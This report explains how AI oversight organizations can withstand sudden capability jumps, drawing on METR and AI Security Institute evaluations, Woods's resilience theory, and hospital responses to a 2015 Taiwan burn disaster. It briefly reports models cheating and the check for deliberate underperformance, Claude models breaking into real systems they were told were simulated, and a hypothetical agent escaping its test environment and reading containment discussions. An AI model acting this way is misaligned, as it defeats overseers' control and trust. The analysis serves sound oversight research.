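# How AI Oversight Organizations Can Withstand Unexpected Jumps in AI Capability

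## What AI oversight organizations do and what a capability surprise is

An AI oversight organization tests, supervises or restricts AI systems. It may be a safety team inside a laboratory, an independent evaluator, or a public body such as a government institute. All of them hire staff, build tests and write rules months or years ahead, based on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and when. A capability surprise occurs when an AI system can do something important sooner than its overseers planned for, or in a way they did not plan for.

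The AI systems involved are mostly large language models, which can now work for hours on their own as "agents" that run commands and write software. How their overseers should organize themselves to survive a surprise is partly a question about AI, but engineers have long studied the same problem in hospitals, transport and other services that run near their limits.

### The overseers and their work

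Oversight teams at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI see a model first, including unfinished versions, and can change it or hold it back, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

Outside evaluators are more independent but have less access. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR assessed whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two parts of that work. An AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating but also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

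That dependence is clearer in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up research inside the company. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, but outsiders cannot check its conclusions against the missing evidence.

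Some oversight organizations are public bodies, and only governments can back their judgment with law. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked AI's hacking abilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The United States began this kind of systematic testing later. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models.

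These organizations divide six jobs among them, done in roughly this order. They forecast which abilities are coming, then build tests for those abilities and run them on each new model. They use the results to make a decision, often by comparing them with a capability threshold, a level of ability that a developer names in advance and at which it has said it will strengthen its safeguards. They then apply safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on who may use the model, monitor the model in use, and respond when something goes wrong. A laboratory does all six jobs, an evaluator mostly tests, and a regulator may do little until it has to decide or respond.

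An error in the forecast affects every later step, because those steps take time to prepare. Evaluators need to start building tests before the model arrives, for example, because they measure how hard a task is by paying skilled people to do it, which can take thousands of hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of devising the tasks.

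### How fast capability has moved

METR mainly measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in its first dataset, released in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. Over a year, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold at the older rate and about 10-fold at the newer one. An overseer who made a twelve-month plan based on the older trend would have prepared for tasks about a third as long as those models could do by the end of the plan.

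ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current pace. Overseers can therefore be fairly confident about how fast time horizons are growing, but much less confident about how long they are now. It remains unresolved whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

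The rapid progress is also concentrated in certain kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures but warned in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that all three lean towards programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, so developers can train models on them intensively. METR's newer tests also suggest that progress is uneven. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Overseers must test abilities that are growing quickly, while AI so far offers little help with the judgment needed to design the tests.

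Scores on a second measure, ARC-AGI-3, rose from near zero to 100% within a year. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it did so only on a test setup adapted to the provider's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%.

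The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recorded a similar gap for the preceding version in September, with 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two such settings in July tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model then solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the public leaderboard had passed the first. The rise in scores since March therefore reflects both new ability and ability that the test setup had hidden.

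Of these figures, the most relevant to oversight concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Even if Mythos Preview was only three months ahead, an organization that planned to finish its safeguards the next quarter could have been caught without them.

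### Four forms of capability surprise

The simplest capability surprise is faster progress than expected on an ability that overseers already measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted the best time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she suspected an acceleration and raised her median to 24 hours, with 40 as her 80th percentile. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model two and a half months older. Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

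In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's original median. But they had switched to a new, harder set of tasks, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. The February figure was also very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. An overseer can be right to feel surprised and still not know, nine months later, how far off the forecast was.

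A capability surprise can also come from an ability that nobody was testing or had a working test for. Finding flaws in software is a different skill from exploiting them, and Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models. It looked at recorded vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious ones was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's program included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Without a test from before the jump, nobody can cleanly separate how much of the increase came from a better model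 and how much came from more searching.

In other cases, the forecast of the ability may be roughly right, but the safeguard turns out to be weaker than its owners believed. Software companies have always taken time to repair known flaws, and the delay is tolerable while writing attack code takes rare skill. A model that writes such code gives defenders less time, even though the repair process hasn't changed. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Some of the model's largest gains came on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in a browser component, with the standard security protections that defenders would rely on left active.

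Finally, danger can appear inside the laboratory before release. A company's own staff and computers are exposed to a model before its launch, which much oversight treats as the moment of decision. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, points to a brief OpenAI report of a breach of the company's own infrastructure on 19 July, during evaluations with ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The breach is also an example of a weak safeguard, since the forms can overlap. AI that speeds up the development of more AI is a slower version of the problem. Newsroom America summarizes METR's Anthropic study as finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company, and such an effect doesn't require a public release.

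Unreleased versions complicate outside testing too. An early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview had hacking abilities close to those of GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic announced in April was much stronger. Some published comparisons used the early checkpoint, and people who relied on them reasonably concluded that the model was unexceptional. The AI Security Institute evaluated the April version and found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, where every other model had failed all ten.

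### Collapsing, degrading and stretching

Two organizations can face the same surprise and fare very differently. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and organizations cope with the unexpected, uses the word "brittleness" for a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond what it can handle. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, he cites hospital emergency rooms as a place to see the alternative to brittleness.

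Suppose a bus crash sends thirty injured people to a small emergency department with ten beds. If the staff treat everyone fully in order of arrival, the department runs smoothly for the first ten patients. But the eleventh, who is bleeding badly, has to wait in a corridor while someone with a sprained ankle has a bed. This is an example of brittle collapse, and a visitor who came while the staff were treating the first ten would have seen no sign of it.

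Graceful degradation means that an overloaded system loses performance gradually and in a chosen order, keeping its most important functions. After the crash, nurses in the emergency department sort patients at the door so that people who would otherwise die get treatment at once, while sprains wait until morning and paperwork goes undone. Graceful extensibility, Woods's own term, is a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprise pushes it to its limits. Within an hour of the crash, the staff have added capacity by turning the recovery room into a treatment area, calling in off-duty surgeons and persuading the wards upstairs to take patients early.

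Degradation gives something up to protect the core, using the capacity the organization already has. Extensibility adds capacity or changes how the work gets done. Degradation depends on a ranking made beforehand, and it works best when the overload is of a familiar kind. If the thirty passengers arrive with a poisoning that the sorting rules do not cover, the ranking is of limited use, and the staff have to find new help and new methods. The two also support each other, because postponing the sprains frees people to open the recovery room.

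An evaluation team faces the same choices when it has three weeks to test one model but receives two, one of which has an ability outside its test plan. It can run every test on the first model and leave the second untested. It can drop its low-stakes tests and check both models for the most dangerous abilities. Or it can borrow specialists from another organization and build a rough test for the new ability within days, if it made the necessary agreements beforehand.

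Most organizations probably overrate their position on this scale. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realize, partly because capable staff anticipate bottlenecks and quietly work around them. Managers see smooth results and may cut the slack that made them possible. Those cuts bring the organization closer to saturation, where it has run out of ways to respond while demands keep coming.

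Safety engineers often start from the hazard rather than the organization. They use the term "barrier" for a safeguard that stops a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It covers the abilities its writers had in mind when they wrote it.

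## How an organization runs out of capacity

In 2018 Woods turned his studies of brittleness into a general theory called graceful extensibility, which starts from the assumptions that resources are always finite and change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) observes that both sound banal, yet people who design systems often forget them. A laboratory forgets them when it staffs its testing team only for the models it expects next year, leaving nobody free to test the ones it doesn't expect.

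Woods derives ten "proto-theorems" from these assumptions. They are general claims stated in words, without mathematical proofs, and they apply to any "unit" that can adapt, whether a person, team, company or government. Some follow almost directly from the assumptions, while others, such as the claim that organizations usually misjudge their own limits, rest on case studies.

### The shrinking range of responses

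The theory starts with the claim that every unit has a limited range of possible responses. Its capacity for maneuver is how much of that range is left, given present and coming demands. An evaluation team's range might include the tests it can run, the experts it can call, the staff it can move from other work, and the delay it can ask a developer to accept. The limits of this range are uncertain and change over time, so the team can't tell exactly how close it is to them.

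Woods next claims that some events will always fall outside the range, and that good performance well inside it does not reliably predict performance at the edge. For example, two evaluators may both deliver every assessment on time for a year. Then a new model can recognize their tests, and one evaluator finds a substitute method within a week while the other has no substitute.

Every unit therefore needs a way to extend its capacity when demand threatens to use it up. This is hardest to do late, because staying in control takes more effort as capacity for maneuver shrinks. For example, a team that already works weekends has little time to train a borrowed specialist.

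Woods wants organizations to manage the risk of saturation, which depends on how much capacity remains compared with how much ongoing and upcoming events will require. An organization can't judge this risk from staff numbers alone, because two free specialists may be plenty in a quiet month but far too few in a month when three laboratories plan launches.

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019) quantifies an aircraft's capacity for maneuver by how much range is left in its actuators, the devices that move its control surfaces. If the autopilot is using 80% of an actuator's range, 20% is left. The measure at each moment is the range left in whichever actuator is closest to its limit. The same approach suits a laboratory, where spare computing power doesn't help if the only biosecurity specialist is busy.

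Conventional autopilots work around damage for as long as they can and then disengage, which may hand the pilot a failing aircraft at the worst possible time. Eraslan and colleagues tested two alternatives in a simulator. In one, the pilot watched the remaining capacity and took over when it ran low. In the other, the autopilot kept flying while the pilot told it roughly how much control power the aircraft had lost and how far to relax its goals. With more relaxed goals, the autopilot follows its commands less exactly but keeps more of its control range in reserve.

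The schemes based on capacity for maneuver produced smaller errors and left more in reserve when an airline pilot and several university students used them in a simulator. The sample was small, and the result isn't an independent check of the theory because Annaswamy had earlier worked with Woods on the same idea. Still, it shows that a controller can gain by giving up some precision early. An evaluation team could similarly shorten its low-stakes tests while it still has slack.

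However, an evaluation team's limit isn't known the way an actuator's physical limit is. There is no agreed way to measure an organization's capacity for maneuver. The first study to test the theory, on the failed Fyra high-speed train, found no such measure in use there.

### Neighbors, viewpoints and self-knowledge

Three of Woods's claims concern networks. No unit has enough range to manage every surprise alone, so units have to coordinate. Each unit can extend or restrict what its neighbors can do. A laboratory that postpones a launch gives its outside evaluator more time to test, while one that delivers a model late and keeps the launch date leaves the evaluator less. Units also change the pressures on one another by pursuing their own goals. If a rival announces a release, a laboratory's managers may shorten testing, and the evaluator may drop its slowest tests even though nobody asked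 it to lower its standards.

A unit that helps another falls behind on its own work. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods uses "reciprocity" for the willingness to give up scarce time or staff now, trusting that the other unit will return the favor. Managers who judge each team only by its own targets discourage this. For example, an evaluator whose funders count completed assessments has good reason not to lend staff.

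Woods also argues that no position in a network is best. Every unit sees from its own position, and any viewpoint that reveals some things hides others. Laboratories, outside evaluators and regulators each see only part of what is happening. Putting one central body in charge would not remove the problem, because its view would be partial too. The theory's only remedy is to compare several viewpoints and investigate where they disagree.

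The same limits apply when a unit assesses itself. It tends to overrate its own capacity and underestimate the demands it will face. Woods adds that units discover where their capacity runs out only through surprise and near-saturation. In AI oversight, that surprise could itself be a catastrophe. Woods would have organizations investigate small surprises that someone caught in time, not only serious harm. The theory leaves open whether small surprises resemble large ones closely enough for this to work.

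### Why efficiency uses up the reserve

The remaining proto-theorem distinguishes two kinds of adaptive capacity. A unit uses base capacity to handle ordinary variation when it is far from saturation, and extended capacity when it nears saturation and its usual responses are running out. It needs both, and they draw on the same money, people and attention.

The choices that help an organization far from saturation are the opposite of those that help near it. Far from saturation, managers count it as an improvement when a team achieves the same results with fewer resources. Near saturation, the team needs to get more than usual out of whatever is at hand, which depends on skills and connections that look idle the rest of the time.

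Suppose an evaluator has ten technical staff, of whom eight run assessments and two build experimental tests and keep in touch with outside specialists. Moving those two into routine work could raise output by a quarter. The benefit would appear in every monthly report, but the loss would appear only when a model arrived that the standard tests didn't fit. Holding half the staff in reserve would be the opposite mistake, because many models would go unassessed, and Woods offers no formula for the balance.

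Woods connects this trade-off with work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle (2000), who showed that systems tuned to withstand the disturbances their designers expected can be fragile to unexpected ones. Woods argues that as systems grow larger and more interdependent, their average performance improves, but big collapses become a larger share of outcomes. An organization's performance can therefore improve for years while it moves towards a sudden failure.

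Woods lists three reasons why organizations tend to dismiss the value of staff who quietly work around unplanned problems. They believe that such problems are rare, that past improvements have made them rarer, and that a bad response means somebody broke the rules. Managers who hold the last belief respond to a surprise by tightening the rules, which makes staff less willing to act on their own judgment. Some staff hide their workarounds and others do only what their job descriptions require, so the organization is less able to handle the next surprise.

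In AI laboratories, Woods's argument is strongest for initiative in finding and reporting problems, and weaker for discretion over whether to stop a launch. A rule that stops a launch when a model crosses a capability threshold exists partly because commercial pressure can distort people's judgment. Staff who were free to reinterpret the rule under that pressure might well decide to launch. Woods also accepts that undirected initiative can leave groups working against one another.

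### A queue near its limit

A simple model from queueing theory shows how quickly a margin can vanish. Suppose an evaluator can complete five assessments a month on average, and four models a month arrive. Both the arrivals and the length of each assessment vary at random, and the evaluator works through a single queue, one model at a time. The mean time from a model's arrival to the end of its assessment is then:

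mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With capacity for five and four arriving, each assessment takes 1 / (5 − 4) = 1 month, including the wait.

Now suppose a capability jump brings more models that need assessment, raising arrivals to 4.5 a month. The new models also need harder tests, which cut capacity to 4.6 a month. Each assessment then takes 1 / (4.6 − 4.5) = 10 months. The delay depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, which has shrunk by 90% even though arrivals rose by only 12.5% and capacity fell by only 8%.

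Neither change would have done much damage alone. The extra arrivals would have raised the mean time to two months, and the harder tests to about 1.7, so an overseer who planned for each separately would have felt safe. With enough spare staff to complete one more assessment a month, the evaluator would cut the mean time from ten months to less than one.

The ten months is a long-run average. An evaluator that started with a short queue would take decades to reach it, and its backlog would only roughly double in the first year. If arrivals exceeded capacity even slightly, the backlog would keep growing and there would be no stable average.

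The queueing model leaves out most of what people do under pressure. It includes base capacity but no extended capacity, so its evaluator can't drop low-stakes tests, assess the most dangerous AI model first or borrow staff. The quality of the evaluator's work also never falls as people tire. The queueing model assumes that AI models arrive independently, but competing laboratories may launch close together, which would lengthen the delays. It also assumes that developers wait for an assessment. If they release without one, the queue gets shorter but the danger grows. An ability for which the evaluator has no test can't be treated as a slow job in the queue, because the evaluator can't assess it until somebody invents a method.

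### Three patterns of failure

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes three ways organizations lose control, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

Decompensation happens when problems spread faster than an organization can decide on responses and carry them out, until it has no capacity left. Fire commanders try to avoid this by keeping some crews uncommitted. They also call for help before they are sure they need it, because crews called once the need is obvious arrive too late. Woods calls anticipation the skill that protects against this pattern.

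Suppose a laboratory's new model triggers three times as many misuse alerts as the last one. The analysts work late and still clear every alert within a day, so response times stay flat for six weeks. Then users begin sharing a way around the model's filters, two exhausted analysts go on leave, and within days nobody is reading alerts in time to act on them. Tracking overtime would have revealed the problem in the first week, but response times didn't show it because the team was using up its spare capacity to keep them flat.

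Groups can also fail by working at cross-purposes, when each does its own job well but makes another's harder. For example, two fire crews spraying water from opposite sides of a building can endanger each other. Organizations guard against this by becoming skilled at coordinating work across roles and levels of authority.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. The laboratory's security team locks the logs and cuts off outsiders' access, but the outside evaluator needs those logs to work out how the agent escaped. Meanwhile, a regulator asks for hourly updates from the engineers trying to contain the agent. All three are acting responsibly, but together they slow the response. Anthropic's redactions of METR's study show a milder conflict of the same kind.

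The third pattern is getting stuck in outdated behavior, in which an organization relies too heavily on what worked before. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA, under pressure to keep up production, discounted evidence that the shuttle program was operating well outside its limits. The skill that offsets this pattern is proactive learning, which means revising methods as evidence builds up, before a disaster forces the change.

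In a hypothetical example from AI oversight, a laboratory measures hacking ability by asking its models questions in a chat. The method has given sensible answers for years. A new model gets an ordinary score, but a contractor reports that the same model, running for several hours with the right tools, broke into a practice network without help. Managers attribute the result to the contractor's unusual setup and approve the launch based on the chat test.

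One of these patterns can lead to another. For example, an overseer that planned around an outdated trend in AI progress would hire too few people. Its evaluation queue would then fill up, and overloaded teams would stop answering requests from neighboring teams. Someone investigating at that point would see poor coordination, even though the problem began with the outdated forecast.

### Woods on AI agents

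Woods applied these ideas to AI agents in a lecture in December 2025. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) addressed how to design agents that coordinate with people and other software when something disrupts their work. Woods described the industry's direction as "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice".

He blamed three forces. Technology companies value speed over foresight about how risks are changing. The hoped-for benefits of autonomous systems create pressure to give them more authority. And because modern systems have many interdependent layers, almost every problem becomes a coordination problem. He pointed to the 20 October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service, when a breakdown in one place interrupted critical services for many unrelated organizations. Outages at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare, which routes and protects web traffic, followed within about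 a month.

Woods describes the danger of capable agents as "strong and wrong". The more capable an agent is, the larger the consequences when it misbehaves, and the misbehavior may not look like a malfunction. Woods draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it may take actions that would be right only in a different situation.

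Incidents from 2026 partly fit this description. During cybersecurity tests that year, Claude models broke into real systems after their testers told them they were in a simulation. According to Anthropic, the models had evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and continued.

Most of the detailed evidence in the lecture came from aviation. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues reanalyzed eighteen incidents and accidents to trace how automation had helped or hindered the crew. They found that one automated system could hide the misbehavior of another, or compensate for it until the aircraft reached a state even harder to recover from. Systems meant to limit failures could themselves fail and mislead the crew. Transfers of control could come late and abruptly, the problem Eraslan and colleagues tried to solve in the simulator. Backups that looked independent could fail together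 because of hidden links between systems.

The comparison with AI oversight is loose, because the crews in these cases were operating automation, whereas a safety team mostly decides whether a model is fit for use. The comparison gets closer as overseers automate their own work. METR, for example, used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning. Woods warned that people need new ways to see what is happening when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. If a laboratory monitored one model with another built similarly, the same weakness might cause both to fail.

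Woods proposed five lines of work. Investigators should study how automation contributed to each incident, for better and worse. Operators need help managing a changing set of agents, and diagrams that help them anticipate what each agent will do next. People and agents should adapt before they approach saturation, guided by their capacity for maneuver. Designers should test how well people and agents coordinate when events interrupt them and how they resume afterwards. On coordination, he cited a study in which AI assistance both helped and harmed people's performance as problem difficulty varied, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint result.

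Woods could cite demonstrations of capacity for maneuver in flight automation and in networks of digital services. For the look-ahead diagrams, he had custom examples but no tools that would work at scale.

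## How hospitals and other services stretched under overload

Much of the evidence that organizations can stretch past their planned limits comes from close studies of single emergencies. One of the most detailed studies covers a cornstarch explosion at a water park party in New Taipei City, Taiwan, on 27 June 2015. The explosion injured 499 people, most of them with serious burns, and they reached 36 hospitals within six hours. Fifteen died, a 3% death rate that Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021) call remarkable by international comparison in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*.

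The researchers invited hospitals that had received many burn patients relative to their size and usual crowding, and four agreed. The researchers interviewed 34 staff and used admission logs to reconstruct how each emergency department filled and emptied. The hospitals' emergency plans did not fully cover a surge on this scale, so staff improvised much of the response.

### One explosion, four hospitals

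| Hospital | Emergency beds | Patients already there | Burn patients received | Minutes from explosion to first arrival | Most patients at once | Hours above normal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial (Tamsui) | 28 | 43 | 60 | 35 | 88 | 5 |
| Taipei Hospital | 20 | 17 | 30 | 92 | 35 | 3 |
| Wan Fang | 26 | 26 | 15 | 183 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Shuang Ho | 34 | 27 | 13 | 105 | 35 | 0.5 |

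Mackay Memorial was the closest of the four hospitals to the park. The first burn patients arrived before there was any clear news of the disaster, when its emergency department was already over capacity. For the next two hours, the department gained a net five patients every 15 minutes. Staff sounded the hospital's emergency alarm only after treating two severe cases. They moved existing patients a few at a time into whatever space they could find, until the department was close to gridlock.

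Fifty minutes after the first wave, an emergency manager from Mackay's hospital network arrived and reorganized the department. He had staff clear the chairs from the waiting room, control who came in, and hang each burn patient's identity sheet on the drip stand by the bed. Doctors put breathing tubes into 20 people that night. Staff opened meeting rooms and shower rooms so people with lighter burns could rinse their own wounds.

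Taipei Hospital was only about two minutes farther from the park by road, but its first burn patient arrived almost an hour later. It was the smallest of the four hospitals, had no burn specialists, and had never handled an incident with more than 15 casualties. One of its vice presidents saw an early news report while away from the hospital and alerted the emergency and surgical managers before the official call came. Staff sounded the alarm before the first burn patient arrived and soon moved most of the other patients into the lobby, and the department didn't run out of space.

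The emergency department ran out of ointment while staff were coating every patient's burns, and a nurse eventually went back to her own intensive care unit to fetch more. Staff also put in no breathing tubes before patients left the department, which was risky for the worst burned. One patient needed a tube after reaching intensive care.

Taipei Hospital had a calmer night than Mackay Memorial, but it also had more warning and received half as many burn patients, so the comparison can't show how much difference the vice president's call made.

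### Acting before the limit is reached

Fire commanders call for help early to try to avoid what Woods, in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, calls "all hands" situations, in which every crew is busy. Under the National Fire Chiefs Council's guidance *Additional resources*, British commanders start judging how much extra help they may need on the way to the fire. They consider the number of emergency calls, what they can see as they approach, and what they know of the site from earlier visits. Commanders who act on such signs will sometimes call crews who turn out not to be needed.

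Officials told Wan Fang Hospital to expect many people with mild burns, arriving by bus. Staff prepared the lobby for them, but fewer patients came than expected, they came by ambulance, and some had severe burns. Staff later moved the patients with mild burns from the lobby back to the emergency department. The wasted effort was minor compared with the trouble Mackay Memorial had finding space once its emergency department was full.

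An AI laboratory is like the hospital nearest a disaster because it sees the problem first, and an outside evaluator may not hear of a new ability until the laboratory reports it. To act early, the laboratory would treat a partly trained model that performs better than forecast the way a fire commander treats a flood of emergency calls, as a reason to respond immediately. It would alert its evaluator and start building harder tests then, before the finished model crosses a capability threshold.

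Signs of a jump in AI capability are harder to read than smoke, though. A team that based its response on the early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have prepared too little for the version Anthropic announced. False alarms also do more harm. A fire commander can send a spare crew home within the hour, but a laboratory that postpones a launch unnecessarily falls behind its rivals, and its managers may discount the next warning. Finally, a second fire crew can do the same job as the first, but there may be no second team anywhere that knows how to test for a new AI ability.

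### Shedding work in a known order

The four Taiwanese hospitals had, on average, between 90% and 95% of their intensive care beds full. Mackay Memorial had 53 intensive care beds and was at 95%, so only two or three were free, and it had 20 people on breathing tubes. *Adaptation Patterns to Cope with Burn Mass Casualty Incidents* (Chuang, Woods and Hou, 2022) describes how Mackay Memorial and Taipei Hospital made room. Intensive care staff asked the families of stable patients to agree to a move, and one commander controlled how many beds came free. When burn patients had to go to an ordinary ward, the commander or the plastic surgeons arranged for doctors there to re-examine them on arrival.

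Many intensive care units make part of this decision before any emergency. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, describes the "bedmeister", a staff member who works out in advance which patients could move to a less intensive unit if someone sicker arrived. These patients are "bumpable", a word that Richard Cook, a physician who studied hospital safety, used in the title of his own work on the practice. Emergency departments do something similar when they place some patients in beds and others in chairs. In a surge, staff already know whose care they can reduce first.

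The bedmeister's list is most useful when the whole hospital is full. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) observed in *Going solid* that in the past, trouble in one part of a hospital usually had little effect on the others. That changes once every bed is full. In one incident, surgeons finishing a routine operation could not send their patient to the recovery room because a patient who needed intensive care was occupying a place there. The intensive care bed held someone well enough for an ordinary ward, and the ward bed held a man waiting for a relative to take him home.

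Miller and Xiao (2007), in *Multi-level strategies to achieve resilience for an organisation operating at capacity*, studied the surgical unit of a trauma hospital, where high demand was routine. They interviewed six people who allocated the unit's resources, including the director, schedulers and charge nurses. Emergency admissions followed short-term patterns nested within longer-term ones, and these patterns dominated decisions at three levels of management. Staff deliberately planned buffers at more than one level, so the unit did not depend on a single reserve. Six interviews at one hospital can show how staff plan these buffers, but not how often the buffers are enough.

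An evaluator could prepare its own bumpable list by marking which tests it would postpone, and for how long, if a new model needed urgent testing. A laboratory could mark which internal uses of AI it would pause to free staff and computing power. But a patient who moves to an ordinary ward still has a bed and a nurse, whereas a test that an evaluator drops produces no information. The evaluator's ranking is also harder to get right. A bedmeister can examine the patients, but an evaluator ranks its tests by the dangers it expects, and the new ability may lie in an area it considered unimportant.

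The Taiwanese hospitals cut back on paperwork first, and the problems that followed are a warning for AI oversight. Staff postponed medical records and handed patients over verbally, with a few documents to follow. This sped up treatment, but all four hospitals ended up with duplicate or missing patient identities and incomplete casualty lists. Mackay Memorial used its ordinary registration system until staff noticed the confusion, then switched to the numbering system for mass casualties.

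The equivalent paperwork for an evaluator is the record of which model version it tested, with which tools and settings. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra depended heavily on such details. This record looks just as easy to postpone under pressure, but an evaluator that lost track of the details might have to repeat the tests.

### Giving authority to the people closest to events

When Hurricane Sandy approached the northeastern United States in October 2012, Woods and two doctoral students, David Deary and Katherine Walker, were already partway through a year-long study of a large American transportation company. The company, which asked not to be named, made hundreds of movements a day and took requests at short notice.

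Ohio State University's *How one Transportation Business Survived Hurricane Sandy* (2013) describes a company that formed a temporary weather team to connect its experts with managers who could commit resources or accept the risk of a particular job. The company scheduled a complete shutdown for when the storm would make landfall and kept accepting work until then. Schedulers could move and protect equipment without asking senior managers. For urgent matters, staff walked across the command center to talk or picked up the phone instead of sending electronic messages. One senior employee said that "getting ready for the storm is a crisis", but that the storm itself was not.

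The company had no injuries and no significant damage to its equipment. It met many last-minute requests but not all of them, and the researchers thought it had restored service about as fast as customers expected. They attributed this success to how well the schedulers knew management's priorities. In Woods's analysis, the initiative of lower-level staff worked because managers had given clear direction and already settled the main trade-offs.

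Authority shifted less formally in Taiwan. A young doctor at Mackay Memorial who worked outside the emergency department foresaw that the burn ointment would run out after patients moved to the wards, and called a supplier for an urgent delivery. Head nurses at both hard-pressed hospitals obtained supplies by skipping the standard inventory procedures, including those for controlled drugs. This saved time but suspended a check that normally keeps track of dangerous medicines.

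In an AI laboratory, the on-call engineer could be allowed to revoke an agent's credentials or halt an internal test without waiting for an executive. Like the schedulers, the engineer would need to know beforehand which harms matter most and how much disruption the company will accept to prevent them. Talking in person has an extra advantage here because an agent with access to the company's messages could read a discussion about how to contain it.

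However, nobody at the transportation company had to be persuaded that a hurricane was coming, and the schedulers had no reason to want their trucks or aircraft in its path. A laboratory's safety and product teams may disagree about whether a danger exists, and the people closest to a model may be the most eager to release it. In the Sandy case, senior managers committed early to a complete stop, and the schedulers had discretion over what happened before it. A laboratory could address its own problem in a similar way by letting staff freely slow or contain a model, but not letting them decide the conditions for its launch.

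### Borrowing from neighbors

The two most overloaded Taiwanese hospitals relied partly on supplies from others. Taipei Hospital got burn materials from allied hospitals, and Mackay Memorial's head nurse borrowed stretchers from ambulances and portable ventilators from other units. Elsewhere, two large medical centers accepted burn patients from smaller hospitals and sometimes put them straight into intensive care. But senior managers also phoned the emergency operations center to ask it to stop sending patients, which protected their own hospital but shifted the load to others.

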